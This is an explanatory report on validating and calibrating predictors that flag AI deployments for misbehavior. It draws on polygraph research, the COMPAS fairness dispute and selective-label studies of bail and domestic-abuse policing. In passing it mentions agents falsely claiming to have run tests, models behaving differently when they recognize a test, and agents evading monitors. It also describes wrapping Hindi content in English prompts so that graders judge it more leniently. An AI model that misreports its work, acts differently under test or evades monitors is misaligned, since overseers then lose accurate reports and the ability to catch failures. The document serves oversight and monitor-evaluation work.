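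Adding new information is a better way to get independent errors than adding another reader of the same transcript. For example, a person could check whether the files an agent claimed to have tested contain any tests. If the flag comes before launch, the team could run the deployment many times in a more realistic copy of its setting. The National Research Council found that polygraph screening had no accurate follow-up test of this kind, only long investigations. AI developers often have one, which is one of the better reasons to expect two-stage screening to work for them, as long as the copy resembles the real setting and the model doesn't behave differently because it recognizes a test.

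### Learning from a handful of bad cases

When misbehavior is rare, there are also few examples of it for training a predictor. Developers often respond by discarding good cases to balance the training set. Elkan calculates how many to discard to shift a learning method from its usual 50% cutoff to another one. For a cutoff of 0.8%, the developer would keep only about 0.8% of the good cases. Elkan argues that such rebalancing has little effect on Bayesian classifiers and decision trees, two standard families of methods. It is usually better to train on the data as they are, estimate probabilities, and apply the cutoff afterward.

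Research on AI monitors has found similar results. *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples* tested probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, on detecting spam and dishonesty. With only 1 to 10 positive examples, probes trained with many negative examples did better on average than probes trained on balanced sets. Adding positive examples written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but adding too many made the probes worse. Larger models needed fewer examples. These results are encouraging for training, but spam and test questions about honesty are much easier to collect than real cases of an agent evading a monitor.

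Validation needs more positive examples than training does. If a detector catches 9 of 10 known bad cases, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from about 55% to nearly 100%. If it catches 90 of 100, the range narrows to about six percentage points either side of 90%. If 4.6 in 100,000 turns are bad, a developer would have to search about 2.2 million turns to find 100 bad ones, using some method other than the detector.

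Developers can stage misbehavior by instructing a model to lie or by setting traps for it, but staged cases may be easier to recognize than real ones. Polygraph researchers also relied on staged cases. The National Research Council estimated polygraph accuracy from 57 studies of specific incidents, typically mock crimes, and judged that polygraphs are almost certainly less accurate in the field. That finding applies to AI only by analogy, but developers should still treat sensitivity to staged misbehavior as optimistic until they confirm it on real cases.

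The share of flags that are correct is much easier to measure, because people can review a random sample of real flags without knowing how many bad cases the detector missed. If 9 of 300 sampled flags are correct, the true share is probably between about 1% and 6%. In the bank example, that range is precise enough to justify extra logging and rule out blocking the release.

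## Checking calibration and error rates across groups

A flag that is right 3% of the time on average may be right 10% of the time for one kind of deployment and almost never for another. A developer who looks only at the average won't notice, and the people who run and use the second kind will face needless delays. The developer can avoid this by checking the predictor separately for each group. But there are several ways to do that, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same predictor, as the dispute over the recidivism score COMPAS showed.

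### The dispute over COMPAS

Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) made the accusation of bias in *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the news organization ProPublica. They obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. The article opens with two thefts of about $80 each. COMPAS gave a score of 8 out of 10 to an 18-year-old Black woman with a juvenile record of misdemeanors, and a 3 to a 41-year-old white man who had served five years for armed robbery. Two years later she had no new charges, and he was in prison for another theft.

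One pair of cases can't show that a score is biased, so the argument relies on the full counts. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats a score of 5 or more as a flag and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. The false negative rate in the table is the share of reoffenders who weren't flagged, or 100% minus the sensitivity.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
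|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flags that were right | 63% | 59% |

Among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have had a low score.

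Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, relied on the last row in its reply. Its standard was *predictive parity*, which requires flags to be right equally often in each group, and COMPAS roughly met it. The scores were also close to calibrated. *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) reports that 60% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants with a score of 7 reoffended.

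Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel criticized ProPublica more sharply in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They objected that ProPublica had tested the score on defendants awaiting trial, although Northpointe designed it for people on probation or parole. They also said ProPublica had merged medium and high scores into one category, treated a difference in average scores as bias, and made too much of a result with a p-value of 0.0578 in a sample of over 10,000. Their main objection was that it had ignored psychologists' standards for test bias, under which a score should predict equally well in each group. In their own analysis, police re-arrested 29% of white and 35% of Black defendants with low scores, 53% and 56% with medium scores, and 73% and 75% with high scores. They added that they were not endorsing COMPAS or the use of risk scores in sentencing.

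They were right that the scores meant nearly the same thing for both groups. Their objection to merging the categories matters less, because when ProPublica counted only high scores as flags, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be falsely flagged. Differences in criminal record don't fully explain the gap. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) found that, among people with no new arrest, the odds of a flag were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and 1.7 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, previous offenses and the seriousness of the charge.

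*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had made an error in building its dataset, which inflated the overall base rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the error hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding stands. But at the lower base rate, the share of flags that were right falls from 61% to about 52%.

The COMPAS score was much less well calibrated by sex than by race, but the problem with sex got far less attention. About 61% of men with high scores reoffended within two years, compared with 48% of women. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County didn't use it.

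### Why equally reliable flags produce unequal errors

ProPublica and Northpointe were both describing the same table, and simple arithmetic connects their measures. Rearranging the earlier formula for the positive predictive value ($PPV$) gives a group's false positive rate $F$ in terms of its base rate $b$ and sensitivity $Se$:

$$F=\frac{b}{1-b}\times\frac{1-PPV}{PPV}\times Se.$$

This is Chouldechova's identity. If two groups have the same $PPV$ and the same sensitivity but different base rates, they must have different false positive rates. Take two groups of 1,000 deployments, and a predictor that catches 60% of misbehavior in each and whose flags are right half the time:

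| Base rate | Misbehave | Correct flags | False flags | Behave well | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 60 | 60 | 900 | 6.7% |
| 2% | 20 | 12 | 12 | 980 | 1.2% |

A well-behaved deployment in the riskier group is more than five times as likely to get a flag as one in the other group. This gap can arise without anyone intending it. As long as the predictor makes mistakes, no change to it can remove the gap while keeping the other two measures equal across the groups.

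In Broward County, a score with a $PPV$ of 61% and a sensitivity of 60% for both races would have had false positive rates of 41% for Black defendants and 25% for white defendants. The difference in measured base rates alone therefore accounts for a gap of about 16 percentage points. The actual gap was 21 points, mainly because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders.

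### Three conditions that conflict

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for probability scores, without any cutoff, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They consider three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- Cases that turn out well have the same average score in each group.
- Cases that turn out badly have the same average score in each group.

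Their theorem is that a score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

The reason takes only a few lines. If scores are calibrated, the average score in a group equals its base rate $b$. Let $x$ be the average score of the well-behaved cases and $y$ that of the misbehaving ones. Then $(1-b)x+by=b$, which rearranges to

$$x=\frac{b}{1-b}(1-y).$$

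The other two conditions require $x$ and $y$ to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, they can match only when $y=1$ and $x=0$, so every misbehaving case has a score of 100% and every other case has a score of zero. If the base rates are equal, a developer can satisfy all three conditions by giving every case the same score, but that score doesn't help in choosing between deployments.

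Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can nearly satisfy all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The result applies to human judgment as much as to software.

When misbehavior is rare, the gap between two groups' false positive rates may be small in percentage points but large as a ratio. Suppose the groups have base rates of 35 and 5 per 100,000, and in both groups a predictor catches 90% of misbehavior and 3% of its flags are correct. The false positive rates must then be about 1% and 0.15%. If a flag means a three-month delay, customers in the first group have reason to complain that they are seven times as likely to be delayed by a false alarm.

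### What each choice costs

Kleinberg and colleagues don't say which condition should give way, and the mathematics can't settle it. Each choice puts the cost on different people.

Northpointe's standard suits the judge, who can read a score of 7 the same way for everyone. But it disadvantages members of the higher-rate group who would not have reoffended. Chouldechova calculates this disadvantage for a policy in which a flag raises the penalty from $t_{min}$ to $t_{max}$. Among people who don't reoffend, the average penalty differs between groups by $(t_{max}-t_{min})$ times the difference in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures, if a flag meant an extra year in jail, Black defendants who didn't reoffend would serve about 2.6 months more on average than white defendants who didn't.

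A court could instead insist on equal false positive rates. Chouldechova found that if the court also wanted flags to be right equally often for both races, the score would have to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders instead of 28%, and their victims would suffer for it. At least in some cases, Chouldechova prefers to let flags be right more often for one group than for the other, for example by using a different cutoff for each. If both races had the score's overall error rates, about 67% of flags on Black defendants would be right, compared with 56% of flags on white defendants. A judge would then have good reason to take a flag on a white defendant less seriously, which would partly undo the policy.

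Corbett-Davies and colleagues argue for a single cutoff for everyone, set by how much harm each kind of error does. They built their own score for violent crime from the records of 3,377 Broward defendants and compared policies that would each detain 30% of them. Equalizing false positive rates would lead to an estimated 7% more violent crime by released defendants than a single cutoff would, and 14% of the people detained would have been released under the single cutoff. But the single cutoff would detain 32% of the Black defendants who committed no violent crime, compared with 14% of the white defendants who committed none. The researchers also note that American courts would probably apply their strictest standard of review to race-specific cutoffs.

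Risk scores can be calibrated and used with a single cutoff, yet still treat groups unfairly. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine two groups, each with a 20% reoffending rate, and a rule that detains anyone with a risk score above 30%. A dishonest official uses criminal records to sort one group into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but gives everyone in the favored group a score of 20%. The scores are calibrated in both groups, but the rule detains nobody in the favored group. A company could do something similar by accident if it scored its own models crudely and other companies' models in detail.

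Changing what happens after a flag may help more. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest supervision instead of jail for some risky defendants, and under Chouldechova's formula, halving the extra penalty halves the gap between groups. AI developers can choose from many mild responses, so they should usually try those before adjusting cutoffs.

### When the base rates themselves are wrong

All of these arguments assume that the measured base rates are accurate, but those rates count arrests rather than crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. If police catch offenders in one group more often than in another, a fairness check based on arrests can mislead.

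Suppose 40% of people in each of two groups reoffend, but police catch 75% of the reoffenders in the first group and 50% in the second, so the recorded rates are 30% and 20%. A score that predicts those rates will pass every calibration check against arrest records, even though it shows a difference between groups that reoffend at the same rate. The theorem's conflict between calibration and equal error rates would also partly result from the arrest records, since the true base rates are equal. More arrests in the first group may then bring more police, who make still more arrests there.

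The distortion is probably smaller for serious crimes. Corbett-Davies and colleagues cite evidence that the racial mix of people arrested for violence matches what victims report. That supports their use of violent crime as the outcome, but it doesn't justify a score that predicts any new arrest, including for minor offenses.

### Groups of AI deployments

The identity and the theorem hold for AI deployments too, although the COMPAS error rates don't carry over. A developer has to decide which groups to check, and these are reasonable candidates:

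| Group | Why measured rates may differ | Who bears a false flag |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | Training differs | The developer and everyone who built on the model |
| Language | Graders know some languages poorly | Speakers who wait for the service or lose it |
| Industry | Tasks and tools differ | Patients, pupils or bank customers |
| Customer size | Small customers supply few cases | Firms that can't afford a delay |
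| Open or closed weights | Nobody sees all the traffic of an open model | Hosts and users who depend on their own copy |

Base rates differ between models. *Wink* (2026) describes a system that looked for misbehavior in 42,807 real coding-agent sessions. It found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to follow instructions in 18.7% of sessions and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13.2%. Part of the gap may come from users giving the two models different work. Whatever the cause, a predictor with 60% sensitivity whose flags are right half the time for both models would have a false positive rate of 13.8% for Sonnet sessions and 9.1% for Opus sessions.

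That isn't unjust to Sonnet. A defendant can object to being treated more harshly because of other people's crimes, but a model family has no such claim. A developer may therefore use a different cutoff for each family if that reduces errors. The arguments about the consequences of errors still apply in full.

Unequal error rates between groups of AI systems can still be unfair to the people who build or use them. A false flag on a Hindi tutoring service affects almost entirely Hindi speakers, so unequal error rates between languages are close to ProPublica's original complaint. Customer size also matters, because a large bank can survive a three-month delay that would ruin a start-up. Even differences between model families can be unfair if a government or a dominant platform does the flagging and its mistakes hurt a small developer's customers.

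Open-weight models are the hardest group to check because they run on computers their developers can't see, while the developer of a closed model can count failures across its own traffic. A lower recorded rate for open models could just mean that fewer people are looking for failures. The fairest comparison runs both kinds of model on the same tasks with the same grader. A forecast that works for one company's models also needs a new check before anyone applies it to another's. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear whether the public WildChat conversations predict the behavior of other companies' models as well as they predict that of OpenAI's, since the conversations came from older versions of ChatGPT.

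### Graders that err more in some languages

There is now good evidence that error rates differ between languages. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, gave eight AI graders the same requests and replies in 23 languages, professionally translated. The graders tended to give higher scores to replies in languages with less text online. With one cutoff for all languages, the share of replies that passed differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages. In the safety tests, one grader passed 23% of replies in English and 67% in Ukrainian.

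The usual check on graders missed this because it only tests whether a grader prefers the better of two replies in the same language. These graders often did so more than 90% of the time, but a grader can rank replies correctly in every language and still be far more lenient in some. Two other models, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, had gaps of 20 and 33 points on the safety tests. Both are now old, and newer graders may do better.

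Separate cutoffs for each language would help with ordinary traffic but are easy to evade. When Zhou and colleagues put Hindi content inside English prompts, a language detector labeled 44% of the mixtures as English. The grader applied its English cutoff to those mixtures but scored them as generously as Hindi, so the pass rate rose from 50% to 75%.

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) measured both kinds of error in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*. They ran five open moderation systems on hateful statements that contain no slurs or insults, and on harmless statements that resemble hate, such as replies that quote an insult to condemn it. The table shows the results for Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B in four of the eleven languages:

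| Language | Harmless statements flagged | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% |
| German | 31% | 16% |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 20% | 77% |

A developer who compared only false positives would conclude that the system treats Hindi speakers best, although it leaves them almost unprotected. Using a bigger model isn't enough to fix this. This model was much better than a smaller version at telling hateful from harmless statements in nine languages, but only slightly better in Arabic and no better in Hindi. Two authors work for a company that builds competing systems, and the model's makers designed it to screen requests to chatbots, not hate speech. Its error rates may therefore be worse here than in normal use, but that doesn't easily explain why it does so much worse in two languages.

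These errors distort base rates just as unequal policing does. If 1% of replies in both English and Hindi contained such hate, this grader would correctly flag about 0.9% of the English replies and 0.2% of the Hindi ones. Hindi deployments would appear to produce a quarter as much hate as English ones. A risk score trained on those labels would look well calibrated in both languages, and the developer would inspect Hindi deployments less.

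Some gaps between groups have causes other than the grader. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested whether prompts that were unusually risky in one language also produced more disagreement among graders. The correlation averaged only about 0.1, so noisy grading explains little of the difference in risk between languages. The test can't rule out leniency shared by all the graders, since that wouldn't make them disagree.

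The choice of test cases can also create a gap in error rates between groups. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), the language model GLM wrongly labeled 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people as hateful, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group. But the test included reclaimed slurs for only some groups, and statements containing them accounted for 8 of GLM's 13 errors on statements about Black people. On matched sentences, the excess fell to 3.6 percentage points, with a plausible range from 0.2 to 7.8. Gaps in how often hateful statements were missed mostly remained on matched sentences. A developer should therefore compare groups on matched tasks before attributing a gap to the grader or the model.

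### How to run the check

The developer should write down the groups, the cutoff and the definition of misbehavior before looking at any results, and then test the grader in each group. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) recommends validating both the grader and its instructions separately for every language. Without seeing the grader's answers, native speakers should label a sample of transcripts from each language group, and people who know the work should label a sample from each industry.

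The next step is to make a calibration table for each group. The table below uses invented numbers. Its last column gives a 95% Wilson interval, a range of true rates compatible with the count. This interval works better for small samples than the usual "plus or minus" formula.

| Group | Predicted rate | Deployments | Misbehaved | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5% | 2,000 | 104 | 5.2% | 4.3–6.3% |
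| Hindi | 5% | 60 | 6 | 10% | 4.7–20% |
| English | 20% | 300 | 57 | 19% | 15–24% |
| Hindi | 20% | 25 | 11 | 44% | 27–63% |

Six cases among 60 Hindi deployments are twice as many as predicted, but chance could explain the difference. Eleven cases among 25 are too many to attribute to chance, so the score is probably too low for the riskiest Hindi deployments. The same table should give each group's false positive rate, sensitivity and share of flags that are correct, since groups can be flagged at very different rates even when the score is calibrated for each.

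With 100 rows, about five intervals would miss the true rate by chance even if every score were right. One way to handle this is to correct significance tests for the number of comparisons, as *SNARE* (2026) does when comparing 20 combinations of coding agent and model with 500 runs each.

The gap between the best and worst group is especially misleading because chance alone can make it large. Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten groups of 100 cases, each with a true error rate of 10%, and the best and worst groups still differed by 9.2 percentage points on average. They recommend shuffling the outcomes among the groups many times to see how large a gap chance produces, and reporting how far the observed gap exceeds it.

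They also estimate that, with a normal error rate of 10%, a check needs about 200 cases per group to have an 80% chance of detecting one group that does 10 points worse, and about 800 to detect a difference of 5 points. Comparing false positives requires well-behaved deployments, which are plentiful, but comparing misses requires bad ones. At the 1.9% rate of severe monitor evasion in SWE-chat, finding 200 bad sessions would mean searching about 10,500 sessions in every group, so most developers will be able to compare false positives long before they can compare misses.

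### Small groups and overlapping groups

Many groups will never have 200 cases. A developer can then use *pooling*, which combines a group's own record with the overall rate. If $k$ of a group's $n$ deployments misbehaved and the overall base rate is $b$, a simple pooled estimate is

$$\frac{k+mb}{n+m}.$$

The overall rate $b$ counts as much as $m$ deployments of evidence. With $b=2\%$ and $m=100$, a group with 4 failures in 20 deployments gets an estimate of 5% instead of 20%. A group with 200 failures in 1,000 gets 18%, because its own record outweighs the overall rate.

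The data should determine $m$. If large groups have very different rates, the average is a poor guide to a new group's rate, so $m$ should be small. Pooling reduces false alarms about small groups, but it can also hide one that is dangerous, so the table should show the raw counts next to the pooled estimates.

Groups also overlap, so a score could be calibrated for Hindi deployments and for hospital deployments but badly wrong for Hindi deployments in hospitals. *Multicalibration*, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson, Michael Kim, Omer Reingold and Guy Rothblum introduced in 2018, requires a score to be approximately calibrated in each of many groups, including overlapping ones. The method searches for a group and a score level at which the predicted and observed rates differ by more than a set tolerance. It moves those scores to the observed rate and repeats the search until it finds no such difference.

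The search has to end, because each correction lowers the score's error by at least a fixed amount and the error can't fall below zero. If a correction moves the scores of a share $s$ of all deployments by a distance $d$ to their observed rate, the average squared error falls by $sd^2$. Suppose the base rate is 5% and every deployment starts with a score of 5%, so the average squared error is 0.0475. If each correction covers at least 5% of deployments and moves their scores by at least 10 percentage points, it removes at least 0.0005, so there can be at most 95 corrections.

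Multicalibration would expose the dishonest official if the list of groups included people in the favored group with long criminal records, because their score would be 20% and their actual rate much higher. But it doesn't equalize false positive rates, and by the theorem, no calibrated score generally can. Multicalibration also requires enough bad cases in every group on the list. The final check requires fresh data, because repeated corrections on the same data will start to fit noise. With only a few dozen known failures, a developer should keep the list short.

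### A model family with no record

A new model family has no cases to tabulate, so an estimate of its misbehavior rate should account for how much earlier families differed from one another. Using only the average of all past deployments makes the estimate look far more certain than it is. Suppose five earlier families had misbehavior rates of 0.5%, 0.9%, 1.1%, 2% and 6% in their first month, an average of 2.1%. If the new family is like another random draw from the same source, there is a one-in-three chance that its rate will fall outside that whole range, because each of the six families is equally likely to have the highest or lowest rate.

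The developer also shouldn't assume that an old risk score will work on a different group of models. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) examined how COMPAS performs for Hispanic defendants and warned that tools developed mainly on white people may predict less well for minorities. By analogy, a score trained on one company's models may depend on warning signs that another company's models don't show.

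It is better to run the new family and a familiar one on the same tasks, log all of the new family's early deployments in extra detail, and have people review a random sample. By the rule of three, 300 reviewed deployments without a failure would put the failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence, if the deployments were independent. They aren't, because they share weights, so the sample should cover many different tasks and customers. The developer should announce beforehand how many reviews without a failure will end the extra logging. Otherwise, new companies and their customers could remain under extra logging because they lack evidence they have no way to supply.

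## Learning from outcomes that the flag prevented or hid

If the developer responds to a flag only with extra logging, the deployment can still misbehave, so the developer eventually finds out whether the flag was right. Stronger responses change the predicted outcome. Suppose a predictor flags 100 deployments, 40 of which would misbehave if nobody acted. The table shows what the logs would contain under each of four responses, and what a predictor retrained on those logs would learn about such deployments.

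| Response to all 100 flags | Would misbehave without it | Do misbehave | Rate the predictor learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 | 40% |
| A fix that prevents half | 40 | 20 | 20% |
| A fix that prevents 95% | 40 | 2 | 2% |
| Block them all | 40 | No outcomes | Nothing |

A more effective fix makes the predictor look less accurate. If unflagged deployments misbehave 2% of the time, the 95% fix makes flagged and unflagged deployments look equally safe. A developer who concludes that the flags are useless and drops the fix will have 38 more bad deployments among the next 100 flagged. Blocked deployments produce no outcomes to learn from, and a careless analyst can make the problem worse by recording all 100 as having behaved well.

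### Prevented or merely unrecorded

Misbehavior can be missing from the logs because someone prevented it or because it happened where nobody was monitoring. For example, if a flag delays a hospital's deployment, the hospital may build the same tool on an open-weight model, and any misbehavior will then happen on computers the developer can't monitor.

*Selective labels* are outcomes recorded only where an earlier decision allowed them to happen or be seen. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) distinguishes them from intervention effects, in which the decision changes the outcome. One of its examples of selective labels comes from child welfare, where agencies record whether a child enters foster care only for the cases they choose to investigate. A child whose case they screen out may still come to harm, but the data won't show it.

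If 20 failures were recorded among the 100 flagged deployments, the fix may have prevented 20 others, or it may have prevented none while another 20 went unrecorded. The logs would be the same in both cases, so the developer needs other evidence to tell which happened.

*Deterrence or Backlash?*, a study of domestic violence in England, found that calls to the police about further violence fell by 51% in the year after an arrest. Victims might have been attacked less often, or they might have been too afraid to call. If they were too afraid, the remaining calls should have been about worse attacks, and calls from neighbors should have fallen less than calls from victims. The researchers tested both predictions and concluded that the violence itself had declined. Arrest also almost eliminated a spike in repeat attacks during the first 48 hours. An AI developer could similarly compare its own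 logs with customers' complaints, which don't depend on the logs, to check whether a flag had reduced misbehavior or only hidden it.

### Judges who release more people than others

*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, gave the problem its name. Its main example is bail, where a court can't learn whether a defendant would return for trial unless the defendant is released. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that release can also depend on the defendant, who may not pay the bail a judge sets. Outcomes are therefore probably missing more often for poor defendants. Similarly, a developer that demands an expensive fix won't learn the outcomes for small customers who give up instead.

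A score trained on court records estimates the risk of the people judges chose to release, a problem De-Arteaga (2018) calls overlooked. Suppose judges release defendants with long records only when their families come to court to support them. If the data don't show whether families came, the score will rate defendants with long records as fairly safe and badly underestimate the risk of those who come alone.

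Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, called *contraction*, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose two judges each see 1,000 similar defendants, and the lenient one releases 900 while the strict one releases 800. The analyst starts with the lenient judge's 900, whose outcomes are known, and removes the 100 that an algorithm rates riskiest, as if they had been jailed. That leaves 800, as many as the strict judge released. If 120 of them missed court, compared with 150 of the strict judge's 800, the algorithm's selection was better at the same release rate.

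This comparison doesn't involve guessing anyone's behavior, but courts must assign cases roughly at random so that the two caseloads are alike. It also can't test a policy more lenient than the most lenient judge's, because nobody knows what that judge's 100 jailed defendants would have done.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) covers about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Cases went to judges almost at random. In one simulation, an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the algorithm could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

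The simulation depends on more assumptions than contraction does. To keep the number of people in jail constant, an algorithm that jails risky people whom judges released must also release people whom judges jailed. Court records show how the released people behaved, but the researchers had to estimate how the jailed people would have behaved if released. Researchers usually assume that they would have behaved like released defendants with similar records.

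Suppose 100 defendants have the same record, and judges release 60, of whom 12 fail to appear. If the other 40 would have failed to appear at the same rate, the rate for the whole group is 20%. But the judges may have jailed those 40 because of warning signs in court that the data don't record. If 40% of them would have failed to appear, the rate for the whole group is 28%, and an algorithm that released them would do more harm than the simulation predicts. Comparing lenient and strict judges is a partial check on this, but it is weaker for defendants whom even lenient judges jail.

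A later estimate for the same city is more cautious. In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) examined how well judges predict who will fail to appear. In a separate paper, Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes about defendants' risk, according to Courthouse News. Together, these studies are good evidence that many judges rank defendants badly. They are much weaker evidence that using the algorithm in court would cut crime by a quarter, since judges may overrule it or care about things it doesn't predict.

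### Police who change the outcome they predict

In domestic abuse cases, police in England and Wales ask the victim 28 set questions and rate the case as standard, medium or high risk. High-risk cases get protective services. If those services work, a correct prediction of violence will look like a false alarm. Grogger, Jordan and Kirchmaier (2026) correct for this in *Explaining the Predictive Performance of Police in Cases of Domestic Abuse* and still find that the officers predict poorly, sometimes worse than chance.

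*An Assessment of Risk Assessment in Cases of Domestic Abuse* (Grogger, 2024) gives figures from an earlier version of the work. It covers about 154,000 incidents in Greater Manchester from 2014 to 2019, and the outcome to be predicted is another call within 12 months involving serious violence or a sexual offense. Before any correction, the officers' ratings had an AUROC of 0.515, compared with 0.5 for guessing. In 88.8% of the cases where serious abuse followed, officers had not rated the case as high risk.

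Preventing repeats in flagged cases could have made officers' miss rate look higher than it was, but the difference would be large only if prevention was very effective. Officers had missed 888 of every 1,000 cases with a serious repeat and flagged 112. If protective services prevented half of the repeats in flagged cases, officers had really identified 224, and their miss rate was still 80%. For the true rate to be 50%, the services would have had to prevent 87% of the repeats in flagged cases, and few interventions of any kind work that well.

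The researchers couldn't compare lenient and strict officers, because police forces don't send officers to incidents at random. Instead, they used a *causal forest*, a method that combines many decision trees to estimate how much an intervention changes the outcome in each kind of case. They used those estimates to work out what would probably have happened without the intervention, and used that to score officers with at least 100 cases. The correction raised true positives and lowered false positives, as it should, but most officers still showed little skill.

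A causal forest relies on the strong assumption that, among cases with the same recorded facts, chance alone decides who gets the intervention. If officers protected victims because of a danger they sensed but never wrote down, the method would underestimate what the services prevented and correct too little. The arithmetic above makes this unlikely to explain the whole result.

In *Criminal Charges, Risk Assessment, and Violent Recidivism in Cases of Domestic Abuse*, Black, Grogger and colleagues (2023) found that pressing charges substantially reduced repeat violence, while the risk assessment process had no discernible effect. Their estimates rest on a similar assumption, but if the services that follow an assessment prevent almost no violence, the predictions are as inaccurate as they appear.

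Statistical models did only somewhat better. Using police records, they reached an AUROC of up to 0.64, and adding the questionnaire's answers hardly helped. The models can also predict only the violence that someone reports to the police, as the Becker Friedman Institute notes. No correction for prevention removes that limit.

A developer can use the same arithmetic, although the officers' error rates don't apply to AI systems. If flags appear to be right 20% of the time but the safety team believes the true figure is 80%, the team is assuming that its fix prevents three-quarters of the misbehavior, and it should have to show that the fix does so.

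### Letting some flagged deployments proceed

Withholding a fix at random is the most reliable way to learn what it prevents. Suppose a developer flags 1,000 deployments, randomly picks 100 to launch without the fix, and fixes the other 900. If 40 of the 100 misbehave, the flags are right about 40% of the time. If 180 of the 900, or 20%, misbehave, the fix prevents about half of the misbehavior. With 100 cases, the 40% estimate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

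To retrain the predictor, the developer weights each of the 100 released deployments by one divided by its chance of release. That chance was one in ten, so each counts ten times and together they represent all 1,000. The developer has to record the chance, observe every released deployment, and stop anyone from overriding the lottery. If a manager removes the ten most alarming cases, the rest no longer represent the 1,000.

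Lenders have a similar choice, since they find out whether an applicant repays only by making the loan. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) relates this to bandit problems, in which a gambler sees the payout only of the slot machine they play. A loan that looks slightly unprofitable can still be worth making because of what the lender learns from it.

The price of learning this way is easy to calculate. If $m$ deployments go ahead without the fix, the risk is $p_0$ without it and $p_1$ with it, and each failure costs $h$, the expected extra harm is

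$$m\,(p_0-p_1)\,h.$$

In the example, the experiment causes 20 additional failures. A developer might accept 20 tutors that make poor remarks until someone corrects them. If each failure were a banking agent's $5 million loss, the experiment would cost $100 million, which is probably more than any improvement in the predictor would be worth. If a system might help someone make a biological weapon, even one random release is indefensible, particularly since the people at risk never agreed to take part.

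Random release is also least informative about rare failures. If each flagged deployment has a 1% risk of failure, 100 independent releases have a 37% chance of producing no failures.

A developer can often randomize something milder. It could randomly choose between two responses that are both safe enough, such as having a person approve every transfer or only those above $1,000. This would show which response works better, but not what would happen without either. The developer could also let the agent request transfers freely but hold every payment for a day, and count a bad request as misbehavior even though no money has left the bank. Or it could randomize only flagged deployments just above the cutoff, where the risk is lowest, though the result would apply only to similar deployments. Each of these designs tests the predictor or the fix, but a separate trial is needed to test whether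 the whole flagging program reduces harm.

### When nobody can randomize the release

Differences between reviewers can partly replace a lottery, because a case that one reviewer blocks might have gone ahead under another. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the choice of reviewer as an *instrumental variable*, something that affects the decision but has no other connection with the outcome.

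Suppose reviewer A lets 90 of 100 deployments launch and 27 of them misbehave, while reviewer B lets 70 of a similar 100 launch and 13 misbehave. The 20 additional launches account for 14 additional failures, so the deployments on which the two reviewers differ have a risk of

$$\frac{27-13}{90-70}=70\%.$$

Reviewer A is probably too lenient. The calculation assumes that A would have launched everything B launched, and that the reviewers affect the outcome only by allowing or blocking the launch. If B also gives customers good safety advice, some of the difference is due to the advice. The two sets of cases must also be alike. A developer can easily ensure this by assigning reviewers at random, but the common practice of sending the hardest cases to the most experienced reviewer makes the sets differ. No comparison of reviewers can estimate the risk of deployments that all of them block.

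Every developer should at least record each intervention as a variable, with its date, type and reason. A model trained on these records can estimate the risk with and without the fix, and the team can base its flags on the latter. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two conditions under which this kind of data yields an exact answer. Among cases with the same recorded features, whether the outcome is visible must be unrelated to what the outcome would be. Every kind of case must also have a real chance of going ahead. If the decision-maker saw information that isn't in the record, the data generally give only a range of possible answers.

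The 100 flagged deployments fail the second condition because all of them got the fix. Even complete logs from these deployments would not be enough on their own to recover the 40%. But a developer can do more than a court to meet the first condition. It can require reviewers to decide from a written file and keep that file, which leaves little room for them to act on hunches that are missing from the data.

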